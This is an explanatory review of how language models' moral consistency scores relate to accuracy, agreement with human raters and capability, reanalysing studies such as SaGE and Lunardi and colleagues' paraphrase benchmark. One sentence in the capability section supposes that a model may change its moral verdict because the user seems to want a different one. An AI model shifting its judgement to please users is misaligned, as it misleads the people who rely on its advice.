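# How moral consistency scores relate to accuracy, human agreement and model capability

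## What the scores measure, and the two questions that get confused

In research on language models, moral consistency means giving the same verdict on a moral question when someone rewords it or asks it again. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue the text it receives, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People ask these chatbots about family quarrels and workplace dilemmas. If rewording a question changes the verdict on the same person from blame to excuse, the advice is unreliable whichever verdict is right. A *consistency score* is any measure of how often a model's moral verdict stays the same under changes that should not matter.

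Consistency scores are appealing partly because they need no answer key. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with some reference standard, while 28 tested consistency. They distrust reference standards because, they argue, reasonable people disagree about most moral problems past a certain level of complexity, and different ways of pooling their judgments yield different "truths" with no basis for choosing between them. They would instead expect a reasonable agent to, among other things, judge similar cases consistently. A supervisor might also hope to use consistency as an *oversight signal*, meaning a measurement for deciding whether to trust, check or reject a model's answer. That works only if consistent verdicts tend to come with right answers, agreement with people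 or general ability, and published findings conflict on whether they do.

### Asking, rewording and asking again

A test starts with a short situation and a choice. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues wrote 687 clear cases and 680 hard ones, with help from earlier models. In one clear case, a driver nears a pedestrian and can slow down or accelerate. In one hard case, a dying mother in constant pain asks her child to help her end her life. The team gave every situation to 28 models in six forms, combining three question templates with both orders of the two options. They asked each form five times for the clear cases and ten times for the hard ones.

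A language model can answer the same question differently if asked ten times, because it draws each next word or word-piece at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most likely candidate. Near zero, the model almost always repeats its answer, but at 1, the setting Scherrer and colleagues chose, it may not. *Resampling consistency* means giving the same verdict when the identical question is asked several times, and it depends on the temperature. *Paraphrase consistency* means giving the same verdict when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) found that raising the temperature made a model's answers to one repeated question less consistent but hardly changed the consistency of its answers to paraphrases.

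A consistency score should count a changed verdict only when the moral facts stay the same, because a model ought to change its verdict when those facts change. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reword the posts by dropping a sentence, changing a trivial detail or retelling the story in the third person. Two reviewers read 100 of these rewrites and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict. Some other variants added new evidence, such as the narrator's admission of having reacted this way before. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new verdict may be a sensible response to such evidence.

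Researchers also have to turn the model's reply into a verdict. Many make the model choose between labels. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, instead let 12 models reply in free text to 50 medical dilemmas and used a second model to extract the recommendation. Its extractions matched a human reader's on all 50 replies they sampled. The simplest score based on such verdicts is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs of equivalent questions that receive different verdicts. Subtracting it from 100 per cent gives a consistency score.

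### What counts as doing well

*Accuracy* is the share of a model's verdicts that match the *reference answers*, the answers that a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) counts as right. In ethics, those answers come from people. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented the best-known example, ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. Crowd workers wrote most of the scenarios, other workers labelled them again, and the researchers removed those with low agreement. From Reddit, they kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement among the voters. The right answer on ETHICS is therefore the one that nearly everyone gave in a pool of English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and the questions were selected because nearly everyone agreed on them. Annotators in India scored 93.9 per cent on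 the commonsense portion.

*Majority agreement* is the share of a model's verdicts that match what most human raters said. It is calculated the same way as accuracy, often with the same labels. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new judgements from three people on each of 500 ETHICS items and compared seven models with the majority. The top three models matched it on 88 to 89 per cent of items. Machidon and colleagues call the majority label a "pragmatic comparison point" and deny that it is moral truth, but another team could report the same calculation as accuracy. So when a study finds that more consistent models are both more accurate and closer to majority opinion, these may be the same finding.

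*Distributional agreement* is how closely a model's spread of verdicts matches the spread among people. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measure it for each dilemma. They ask the model as many times as there were human judgments, then calculate the difference between the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of the model's replies that did. A gap of zero is a perfect match. This measure differs from the other two, since a model that always sides with the majority has full majority agreement but doesn't match the distribution wherever people are split.

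*Capability* means general ability, which researchers measure by the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), the model's generation, or its scores on benchmarks unrelated to morality. These measures can rank models differently. Among the 34 models that Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.79 on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, while the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse averaged 0.75. A claim that consistency rises "with capability" therefore needs to specify the measure used.

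### One dilemma, twenty verdicts

An invented case shows how the scores are calculated from the same verdicts. Nadia has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Friday evening her brother, who is recently divorced and unhappy, asks her to spend the day with him, and she texts the friend to cancel. In a panel of 100 people, 70 say that cancelling was acceptable and 30 say it was wrong. A benchmark adopts the majority verdict, "acceptable", as its reference answer. A model then receives the story in five wordings, four times each.

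| Wording | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original, in Nadia's own voice | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 2. Sunday in place of Saturday | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 3. Shorter sentences | acceptable | acceptable | wrong | acceptable | acceptable |
| 4. Retold in the third person | wrong | wrong | acceptable | wrong | wrong |
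| 5. A remark about the weather added | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

Four samples of one wording form six pairs, so the five wordings give 30 pairs. Wordings 1, 2 and 5 contain no disagreement. Wordings 3 and 4 each contain one verdict that differs from the other three, which gives three disagreeing pairs per wording. The flip rate across samples is therefore 6 out of 30, or 20 per cent.

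The five verdicts in the last column form ten pairs. The verdict on wording 4 disagrees with each of the other four, so four of the ten pairs disagree, and the flip rate across wordings is 40 per cent.

Sixteen of the 20 verdicts are "acceptable", so accuracy on this item is 80 per cent. A real benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of items.

The model's answer was "acceptable" 80 per cent of the time and the panel's was 70 per cent of the time, so the model's gap from the panel was 10 percentage points.

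A model that answers "acceptable" all 20 times has a flip rate of zero, perfect accuracy and a gap of 30 points. One that answers "wrong" all 20 times also has a flip rate of zero, but its accuracy is zero and its gap is 70 points. A model that answered "acceptable" at random 70 per cent of the time, matching the panel, would have no gap on average, but any two of its answers would have a 42 per cent chance of differing (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). On contested questions, then, a model cannot be perfectly consistent and also match the distribution of human answers. Chandak and colleagues make the same point about doctors: where physicians split 55 to 45, a model that reflected the profession would have to answer in roughly those proportions.

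The counting rule also affects the score. If the original had been compared only with each of its four rewordings, the same table would have given one flip in four, or 25 per cent instead of 40. Published figures depend on similar choices. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare each reworded verdict with the most common verdict over three runs of the original, and find that small surface edits flip 7.5 per cent of verdicts. They compare this with a "noise floor" from plain re-asking, which averages 8.3 per cent over their four models, and conclude that surface edits add little instability beyond that of re-asking. But their noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which three runs were not unanimous. In a two-to-one split only two of the three pairs disagree, so 8.3 per cent of dilemmas is roughly 6 per cent of pairs, and by that measure the edits probably do add a little instability. The 24.3 per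 cent they report for retelling a story from another point of view is well above the noise floor by either measure.

### Steadier models and steadier answers

The question "does consistency go with accuracy?" can mean two things. It can mean whether more consistent models are also more accurate, which matters to a company choosing which model to buy. An *across-model correlation*, which treats each model as one data point, helps answer this. The question can also mean whether a single model's more consistent answers are its more accurate ones. A supervisor who already has the model needs to know this to decide which of its verdicts to send to a human, and the relevant measure is an *across-question correlation*, which treats each question as one data point.

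The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose three models each judge 100 moral questions, each worded several ways. A question counts as steady if the model gives the same verdict on every wording, and as right if its verdict on the original wording matches the reference answer.

| Model | Steady questions | Right among the steady | Flipping questions | Right among the flipping | Overall accuracy |
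|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 63 (70%) | 10 | 4 (40%) | 67% |
| Q | 70 | 56 (80%) | 30 | 15 (50%) | 71% |
| R | 50 | 45 (90%) | 50 | 30 (60%) | 75% |

In each of these models, steady verdicts are right 30 percentage points more often than flipping ones, so it makes sense for a supervisor to check the flipping ones first. But the steadiest model, P, is also the least accurate, so a buyer who relied on the consistency score would choose the worst of the three. The reverse would happen if the three models, from steadiest to least steady, had overall accuracies of 85, 75 and 65 per cent, and each was right equally often on its steady and flipping questions. The score would then rank the models correctly by accuracy, but it wouldn't help a supervisor decide which of a model's answers to check first.

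It also matters what consistency is being compared with. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 200 of their dilemmas to each model 15 times and found that, within each model, the dilemmas whose verdicts varied most on re-asking were also more likely to get a different verdict when reworded. This comparison across questions is useful for predicting fragile verdicts with little effort. But it relates one kind of inconsistency to another and uses no reference answers, so it is not evidence that the steadier verdicts are better.

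### Correlations from a handful of models

A correlation coefficient (*r*) is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. At 1, every increase in one goes with a proportionate increase in the other, and at −1 with a proportionate decrease, as with consistency and accuracy across models P, Q and R. Around 0, a straight line is no help in guessing one from the other. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for. In the 15-run experiment, the correlation between varied verdicts on re-asking and flip rates ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so varied verdicts accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in flip rates for GPT-4.1 and 24 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

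By convention, researchers call a correlation *significant* when chance alone would produce one that strong less than one time in twenty. The fewer the data points, the stronger the correlation must be. With 5 models, *r* must reach about 0.88 in either direction; with 9, about 0.67; and with 30, about 0.36. A correlation that is not significant could be due to chance, but the two quantities may still be related, since even a strong relationship can miss the threshold when there are few models.

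Bonagiri and colleagues, for example, measured consistency and accuracy for nine models on two non-moral benchmarks: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible continuation of a passage. They observed no significant correlation. Their published scores give an *r* of about 0.28 on TruthfulQA and about 0.62 on HellaSwag, which is fairly strong but just short of statistical significance. By the usual calculation, an *r* of 0.62 from nine points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.9, a range that includes both no relationship and a very close one. The real uncertainty is greater still, because five of the nine models are different sizes of one family, OPT, and so hardly count as five independent cases.

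Using too few questions causes a similar problem. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, measured paraphrase consistency in five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ten pairs of equivalent scenarios. Every family gave matching verdicts on nine or all ten pairs. The top and bottom scores therefore differ by only one pair, which is too small a difference to rank the families because Madur puts the margin of error at roughly 0.20 either way. When nearly all models score this close to the maximum, there is very little variation from which to calculate a correlation across models.

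Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that consistency and accuracy are separate properties, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other. A second view is that consistency comes with capability. Lunardi and colleagues found that, among models above roughly 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also answered more consistently when questions were paraphrased, but those questions covered science, reading and common sense, not morals. The third view, which the title of *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) nearly states, is that inconsistency can reveal bad judgment, but consistency isn't proof of good judgment, because a test can give the same result each time (reliability) without measuring what it is meant to measure (validity).

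## The view that consistency and accuracy are separate properties

A benchmark usually asks each question once and checks the answer against a key, so it can't show whether another wording would have changed the answer. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that accuracy scores leave out something important, especially for moral questions, which often have no agreed answer. The view that consistency and accuracy are separate properties goes further. On this view, a high score on one gives little reason to expect a high score on the other, because some models are consistently wrong and some fairly accurate models change their answers when someone rewords the question.

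Consistency and accuracy can't be separate at the top of the scale, because a model that answers every wording of every question correctly is also perfectly consistent. Lower on the scale, the two scores can diverge, and finding out how often they do requires measurement.

### How the SaGE study scored moral answers

SaGE dates from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, and all the models it tested are now several generations old. Bonagiri and colleagues drew 10,000 questions at random from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of 38,000 exchanges in which people asked chatbots moral questions. They used the language model Vicuna to write five paraphrases of each question and filtered these with an automatic measure that favours sentences with the same meaning but different words. Eleven models answered the paraphrases, including five sizes of OPT, an early family of freely available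 models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which answered only a tenth of the questions because access was limited.

The models answered in free text, and two answers can differ in wording and detail but rest on the same principle. To tell whether answers agreed, the team had a language model turn each one into a "rule of thumb", a short general judgement about right and wrong. In one of the examples they gave it, the question is when it is worth fighting a losing battle, the answer is never, and the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." Another program then converted each rule into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning, and the team compared the lists for each question.

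SaGE (Semantic Graph Entropy) combines the average similarity of the rules with their entropy, which here measures how evenly that similarity is spread among them. A higher score is supposed to mean more consistency, but the equations as printed do not produce the published scores. If the average similarity is 0.6 and each rule resembles the others equally, the printed formula gives 1.6, but the published scores run from 0.146 to 0.681. The entropy term lacks a minus sign, and restoring it lowers the result to 0.4. But then a set of rules with an average similarity of 0.9 would score only 0.1, so more similar rules would look less consistent. The published scores make sense if the team left out the final step, which subtracts the result from one. SaGE is then close to a plain average of how similar the rules are. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Bonagiri, 2025), a master's thesis by the study's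 first author, repeats the equations unchanged.

A SaGE score measures the average similarity between a model's answers, not how often its verdict flips. Bonagiri takes the top score of 0.681 to mean that even the best models fail to reason consistently more than 30 per cent of the time, but five answers that reach the same verdict for slightly different reasons could also score 0.68, and two opposite verdicts can use nearly the same words. To check the score, the team had three people judge whether pairs of answers to 500 of the questions meant the same thing. SaGE correlated with their judgements at 0.56 when calculated from the answers and at 0.59 when calculated from the rules. This is better than the older measures the team tried, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in the human judgements.

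The table gives the published SaGE scores for all eleven models on the moral questions. It also gives SaGE scores and accuracies for nine of them on two non-moral benchmarks.

| Model | Moral questions: answers | Moral questions: rules | TruthfulQA: SaGE | TruthfulQA: accuracy | HellaSwag: SaGE | HellaSwag: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.243 | 0.252 | 0.258 | 0.357 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
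| OPT-1.3B | 0.263 | 0.268 | 0.258 | 0.260 | 0.162 | 0.537 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.277 | 0.284 | 0.282 | 0.374 | 0.151 | 0.614 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.282 | 0.290 | 0.285 | 0.351 | 0.156 | 0.687 |
| OPT-13B | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.315 | 0.341 | 0.146 | 0.712 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.405 | 0.407 | 0.421 | 0.567 | 0.529 | 0.756 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.584 | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.343 | 0.289 | 0.781 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.362 | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.786 |
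| Llama-2-13B | 0.595 | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.374 | 0.520 | 0.819 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 | – | – | – | – |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4, its more capable successor, whether SaGE compared answers or rules. This gives some support to the view that a more capable model is not necessarily more consistent. The rest of the ranking is less reliable. On answers, both GPT models scored higher than all the others, but on rules they scored lower than Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B, and GPT-4 also scored lower than the much smaller Llama-2-7B. This may be because extracting the rules adds noise. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can produce inconsistent rules, though they expect the effect to be minor.

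### Testing the claim of independence

Bonagiri and colleagues had no answer key for their moral questions, so they tested whether consistency correlated with accuracy on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. They found no significant correlation and called consistency and accuracy "independent problems". But with only nine models, a correlation had to reach 0.67 to be significant, so the correlations they found, about 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on HellaSwag, don't rule out a link.

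If the true correlation on HellaSwag were 0.62, consistency would account for almost 40 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so the two would not be independent. To show that two properties are nearly unrelated, a study has to rule out any sizeable correlation in either direction. Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, a study would need nearly a hundred models to narrow the plausible range for the true value to between −0.2 and 0.2.

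With so few models, a single one can also change the result. The correlation on TruthfulQA drops from 0.28 to 0.12 without OPT-1.3B, which has by far the lowest accuracy on that benchmark, and rises to 0.37 without Mistral-7B, which has by far the highest.

The HellaSwag correlation of 0.62 has a different weakness, because it mostly reflects a difference between two kinds of model. The correlation is about −0.81 among the five OPT models and about 0.08 among the other four, which, unlike the OPT models, had extra training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The overall figure is positive only because those four are both more consistent and more accurate than any OPT model. It is therefore weak evidence for or against a general link.

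The consistency scores in these correlations come from the answers to TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. Bonagiri and colleagues did not compare the moral scores with accuracy on any task, but the table has the figures needed to do so. Across the same nine models, moral consistency correlates with accuracy on HellaSwag at about 0.70 when SaGE compares answers and 0.75 when it compares rules, and both values pass the threshold. The correlations with accuracy on TruthfulQA are only 0.21 and 0.24. The HellaSwag result calls for caution because HellaSwag is one of two benchmarks tried, and five of the nine models are again sizes of OPT. HellaSwag also tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending of a passage, which is not a test of moral judgement. Even so, the study's own data hardly support the thesis's later statement that consistency and accuracy are "fundamentally independent dimensions of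 model performance".

### Moving one without the other

Two earlier papers on TruthfulQA reached the same conclusion as the SaGE study, and they contain better evidence for it than the correlations they cite. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) tested four OPT models and GPT-3 on 3,962 paraphrases of the benchmark's 817 questions. They used other language models to judge whether two answers meant the same thing, and concluded that consistency and accuracy "seem to reflect orthogonal properties".

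The correlations behind that statement compare a single model's answers across questions. The model is OPT-2.7B, and the strongest correlation between any consistency measure and any accuracy measure is −0.25. Correlations within one model can't show whether more consistent models are more accurate. The scores that Raj and colleagues published for the five models don't settle this either. Among the four OPT models, consistency and accuracy correlate at about −0.93 on one pair of measures. When GPT-3 is included, which is far larger and scored highest on both, the correlation is about +0.76. Neither correlation is significant with so few models, and GPT-3 answered only 100 of the questions.

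*Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) widened the comparison to eight models and described consistency and accuracy as "independent properties". It scored accuracy in two ways, both based on how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. Across the eight models, consistency under paraphrase correlates at about −0.47 with the first measure, which counts shared words. It correlates at about −0.77 with the second, a trained model's rating of similarity in meaning, which is statistically significant for eight models. If anything, the more consistent models in this group were less accurate.

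TruthfulQA probably explains part of this. Larger models within the OPT family tend to repeat more of the misconceptions it tests for, while also answering more consistently. Raj and colleagues noted this in 2022 and called for further tests on benchmarks where larger models do better. Their two accuracy measures are also crude, and correlate with each other at only 0.41 in the 2023 paper, which they call a moderate correlation. Yet in the same analysis, which uses answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one consistency measure correlates with the second accuracy measure at 0.44. The sign of that correlation is uncertain, because the table prints every value as positive, even where the measures should run in opposite directions. Its size is still hard to reconcile with the claim that consistency and accuracy are "independent".

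The stronger evidence comes from changing how a single model produces its answers. In the 2022 experiments, Raj and colleagues ran each model once choosing the most likely word at every step and once with some randomness. For OPT-2.7B, randomness cut the paraphrase consistency score from 37.6 to 14.2 but raised the word-overlap measure of accuracy from 35.2 to 40.0.

In 2023, Raj and colleagues tried a method called Ask-to-Choose. They collected a model's answers to several paraphrases of a question, showed them to the model as a list of options and asked it to choose the most correct one. For text-davinci-003, this more than doubled one consistency score, from 35.5 to 84.4. Its accuracy hardly changed, going from 42.1 to 41.0 on one measure and from 43.9 to 45.5 on the other. With StableVicuna-13B, the same method lowered the consistency score from 24.9 to 10.3, while the second accuracy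 measure rose from 43.1 to 63.4.

These experiments compare a model with itself, so differences in size or training can't explain the results. They show that a change in method can greatly alter consistency while barely changing accuracy, or can even raise one while lowering the other. Bonagiri and colleagues also raised the consistency of GPT-3.5 by giving it a rule of thumb to follow, but did not measure accuracy in that experiment.

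### Steady and wrong

Other fields offer clear cases of models that are consistently wrong. Hariprasad (2026) tested five models small enough to run on an ordinary computer in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*. Each model answered 200 questions from each of three medical benchmarks. Each question came in five styles, including a formal version, a plain-language version and one that told the model to respond as a practising physician. Hariprasad measured consistency as the share of the five answers that matched the most common one, and accuracy by whether that answer was right. The temperature was zero, so differences between answers came from the prompts, not chance.

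Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on all three benchmarks, with scores between 0.845 and 0.888. It was also the least accurate of the four models trained to follow instructions, at 33 to 43.5 per cent. Meta's Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 0.774 to 0.807, but answered 49 to 65 per cent of questions correctly. The difference in accuracy between the two models narrowly misses statistical significance on the questions from the United States medical licensing exam, as does the difference in consistency on the biomedical research questions. Both differences are statistically significant on the questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The fifth model, Meditron, was less accurate than Gemma 2 on every benchmark, but it was not trained to follow instructions and often failed to give a usable answer.

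Consistency can also be a poor guide to accuracy within a single model. On the licensing exam, Gemma 2 gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 of the 200 questions, and it was wrong on 77 of those and right on 50 (39 per cent). It got 80 questions right overall, so it must have been right on 30 of the 73 questions where its answers varied (41 per cent). A doctor would therefore have gained nothing by trusting Gemma 2 more when rephrasing didn't change its answer.

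Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 may answer consistently but wrongly because it was trained to imitate a larger model. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.2 was also trained partly on larger models' outputs and was more accurate. Some of the prompts also do more than reword the question. Telling Phi-3 Mini to act as a physician lowered its accuracy on the licensing exam by 21.5 percentage points compared with the most minimal prompt. A consistency score that includes such prompts partly measures how a model responds to being given a role.

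An eye-chart experiment found an even wider gap between consistency and accuracy. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, showed Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini charts on which the letter E points left, right, up or down. On four of the charts, all 61 letters point the same way, and the researchers counted a reading of one of these as consistent if the model gave every letter the same direction. In its faster mode, Gemini did so 96 per cent of the time, but only 43 per cent of its readings across all the E charts were correct. It was almost perfect when all the letters pointed right, but only 1.4 per cent correct when they all pointed down and never correct when they all pointed up. Gemini strongly tended to answer "right", which made it both consistent and inaccurate.

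This kind of consistency is agreement among a model's answers for identical symbols in one picture, which is quite different from consistency across rewordings of a moral question. A second comparison by Wasif and colleagues is closer to rewording. They gave each model two versions of the instructions, one of which included a rule for working out which way an E points. In its faster mode, Claude settled on the same direction under both versions for every uniform chart, but it read none of the upward-pointing letters correctly and mostly took them to point down.

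Wasif and colleagues also tested another signal that needs no answer key: how often a model agrees with the most common reading across all the models. Across eight combinations of model and mode, this agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.998. The figure is slightly inflated because each model's own readings count towards the most common one. The method also depends on the majority being right, as it was for most of the charts. For moral verdicts, nobody can confirm that the majority is right without an answer key, and the signal was attractive because it didn't need one.

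Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, used a guessing game to make a broader argument. A model is given a secret pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and must hint at it by picking one option from a fixed menu. "About the size of a football" fits that pair best, but it also describes 468 of the 1,118 objects in the pool, so it does little to help a listener. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits somewhat less well but describes only 231. Because the menu is short, Huynh could calculate exactly how a player would score by always choosing the best fit, always choosing the most informative hint, or choosing at random.

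Huynh tested seven models under three scoring rules, giving 21 combinations. In all of them, the model's choices depended reliably on the objects it was given, so it was not just favouring certain options. Yet in eight combinations, its position between the best-fit player and the most-informative player could not be statistically distinguished from a random player's. In five, its hints described the objects worse than random hints would have. How strongly the choices depended on the objects had a correlation of only 0.30 with how far they were from random play. Huynh concludes that a reliable response to the input is evidence of competence only if there is an independent standard to compare it with, and extends this to tests that reword or repeat a question.

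The eight combinations support that conclusion, because each shows dependable behaviour without the competence it might suggest. The correlation of 0.30 adds less support, because the 21 combinations come from only seven models and, even if they were independent of one another, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.65. Sensitivity to the objects is also a different property from paraphrase consistency, since it concerns whether a model's choice changes when it should.

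### What is missing for moral questions

The evidence is strongest for the claim that a model can be consistent without being accurate. Gemma 2 and Gemini gave consistent wrong answers, and Ask-to-Choose made a model much more consistent without making it much more accurate. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the two are generally unrelated, and none of the experiments above compares moral consistency with moral accuracy.

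*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It compares models' accuracy on moral benchmarks when they reason within one ethical framework and when they switch between frameworks. Models were right 2 percentage points more often when their reasoning was stable, but most of the comparisons were not significant. With stable reasoning, GPT-5 was 6.7 points more accurate and Llama-3.3-70B was 2.2 points less accurate. On one benchmark, Moral Stories, the estimated difference was −0.6 points, with a range of −7.5 to +6.1, so there could be a real effect in either direction. When the researchers forced models to stay within one framework, accuracy fell by 7 points. They suspect that stable reasoning has a small advantage because easy cases produce both stable reasoning and right answers.

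However, a model can switch moral frameworks without changing its verdict. It might condemn an act first because it breaks a promise, and then because of the consequences of breaking that promise. These results therefore don't settle whether models that give the same moral verdict across paraphrases are more accurate.

No study cited here correlates moral consistency with moral accuracy across many current models. Such a study would need a harder consistency test than Madur's ten pairs of scenarios, on which all five model families scored close to the maximum. Madur's other test, which changed only the demographic details of the people in a scenario, left more room for differences. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten sets of scenarios when it answered at once, but on one of ten when it reasoned first. The largest comparison across models so far uses non-moral questions.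 Lunardi and colleagues found a negative correlation between consistency and accuracy among smaller models (−0.51) and a strong positive one among larger models (0.79) in that comparison.

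## The view that consistency comes with capability

The correlations that Lunardi and colleagues found, negative among small models and positive among large ones, suggest that a third property may link consistency and accuracy. According to the view that consistency comes with capability, a capable model works out what happened and judges that, rather than reacting to the words of the question as a weak model does. If someone retells Nadia's story in the third person, a capable model should recognise the same broken promise and unhappy brother, and give the same verdict. It should also be right more often, because it has understood the facts that the verdict depends on.

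On this view, capability causes both consistency and accuracy, much as growing older makes children taller and better at reading. Larger and newer models should therefore be more consistent and more accurate, and the two scores should be correlated in any group of models that differ widely in capability.

The argument assumes that models change their verdicts mainly because they misread the case, but a model might understand the case and still change its verdict because the user seems to want a different one. The argument also assumes that a model that understands a case will judge it correctly. This is more plausible for physics questions than for moral ones, since two people can agree on every fact of Nadia's Saturday and still disagree about whether she behaved badly.

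### The evidence from non-moral questions

Lunardi and colleagues took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each. The models then answered all six wordings of each question, choosing from four options. They always gave the most probable option, so sampling added no randomness. Depending on the benchmark, the average model gave the same answer to all six wordings on roughly 70 to 85 per cent of questions.

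Consistency falls as accuracy rises among the smaller models (−0.51), but rises with accuracy among those above about 15 billion parameters (0.79). Plotted together, the two trends form a U, with high consistency at both the lowest and the highest accuracies.

The published accuracies suggest why the left arm of the U exists. The six least accurate models have almost identical scores, with all six getting 22 per cent on one science benchmark, 25 per cent on HellaSwag and 27 per cent on another science benchmark. Random guessing is unlikely to produce such a close match, so the models probably gave the same option number for nearly every question. Their scores would then be the share of questions for which that option was correct. A model that always answers "1" is perfectly consistent because its answer doesn't depend on the question. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat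 their answers because they understand little, but say that this doesn't explain why the most consistent models are also the most often wrong. Always choosing the same option would explain this, since that option is right only about a quarter of the time when there are four to choose from.

These six models account for about a quarter of the points in the small-model group, so models that could not do the task at all probably explain much of the −0.51. Models in the middle can respond to the question, but their answers still vary with its wording, while the best models usually answer correctly however it is worded.

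The 0.79 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each point is one model on one benchmark, so a single model contributes six points. Only eight of the models are known to have more than 15 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, may be a ninth. Among those nine, about two thirds of the variation in accuracy is between benchmarks and only about a quarter is between models. All nine scored much lower on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school English exams, than on the science questions of SciQ, and models were also less consistent on RACE. Part of the correlation may therefore come from hard questions making every model less accurate and less consistent, which would happen even if all nine were equally capable.

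Still, the most accurate models were among the most consistent, as the capability view predicts. The models are also old. Newer ones can answer nearly all such questions, so testing their consistency requires a stricter standard.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model got all four questions right on every try, their average fell to 85.8 per cent, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra,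 reached 92.4 per cent.

Kelly and colleagues also compared what models can do at their best with what they do every time, and published both figures for 12 of the models. Given four tries, each of the 12 could solve at least 98.5 per cent of the families, but the share they solved every time ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent. On a test that gives credit for one success in four, these models would score almost equally, despite large differences in how dependable they are. Whether consistency comes with capability therefore depends heavily on which of the two measures a researcher uses for capability.

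The exam can't show how consistency relates to accuracy, because its strict score requires both. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would get no credit for consistency. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that are difficult for models, keeping an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four tries.

### Do larger models give steadier moral verdicts?

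There is little direct evidence on moral questions. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) adapted the Moral Machine in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare when a crash was unavoidable. The choice might be between a boy and an elderly man, or between two people and three. To test paraphrase consistency, the researchers gave five wordings of each dilemma to the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 in 14 languages, including English and Uyghur.

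In 75.9 per cent of cases, at least four of the five wordings received the same answer. Choosing each answer by coin toss would produce that much agreement in 37.5 per cent of cases. The 70-billion-parameter model was the more consistent of the two, which fits the capability view. But this is only one pair of models from one family, and the more capable GPT-4 had a lower SaGE score than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

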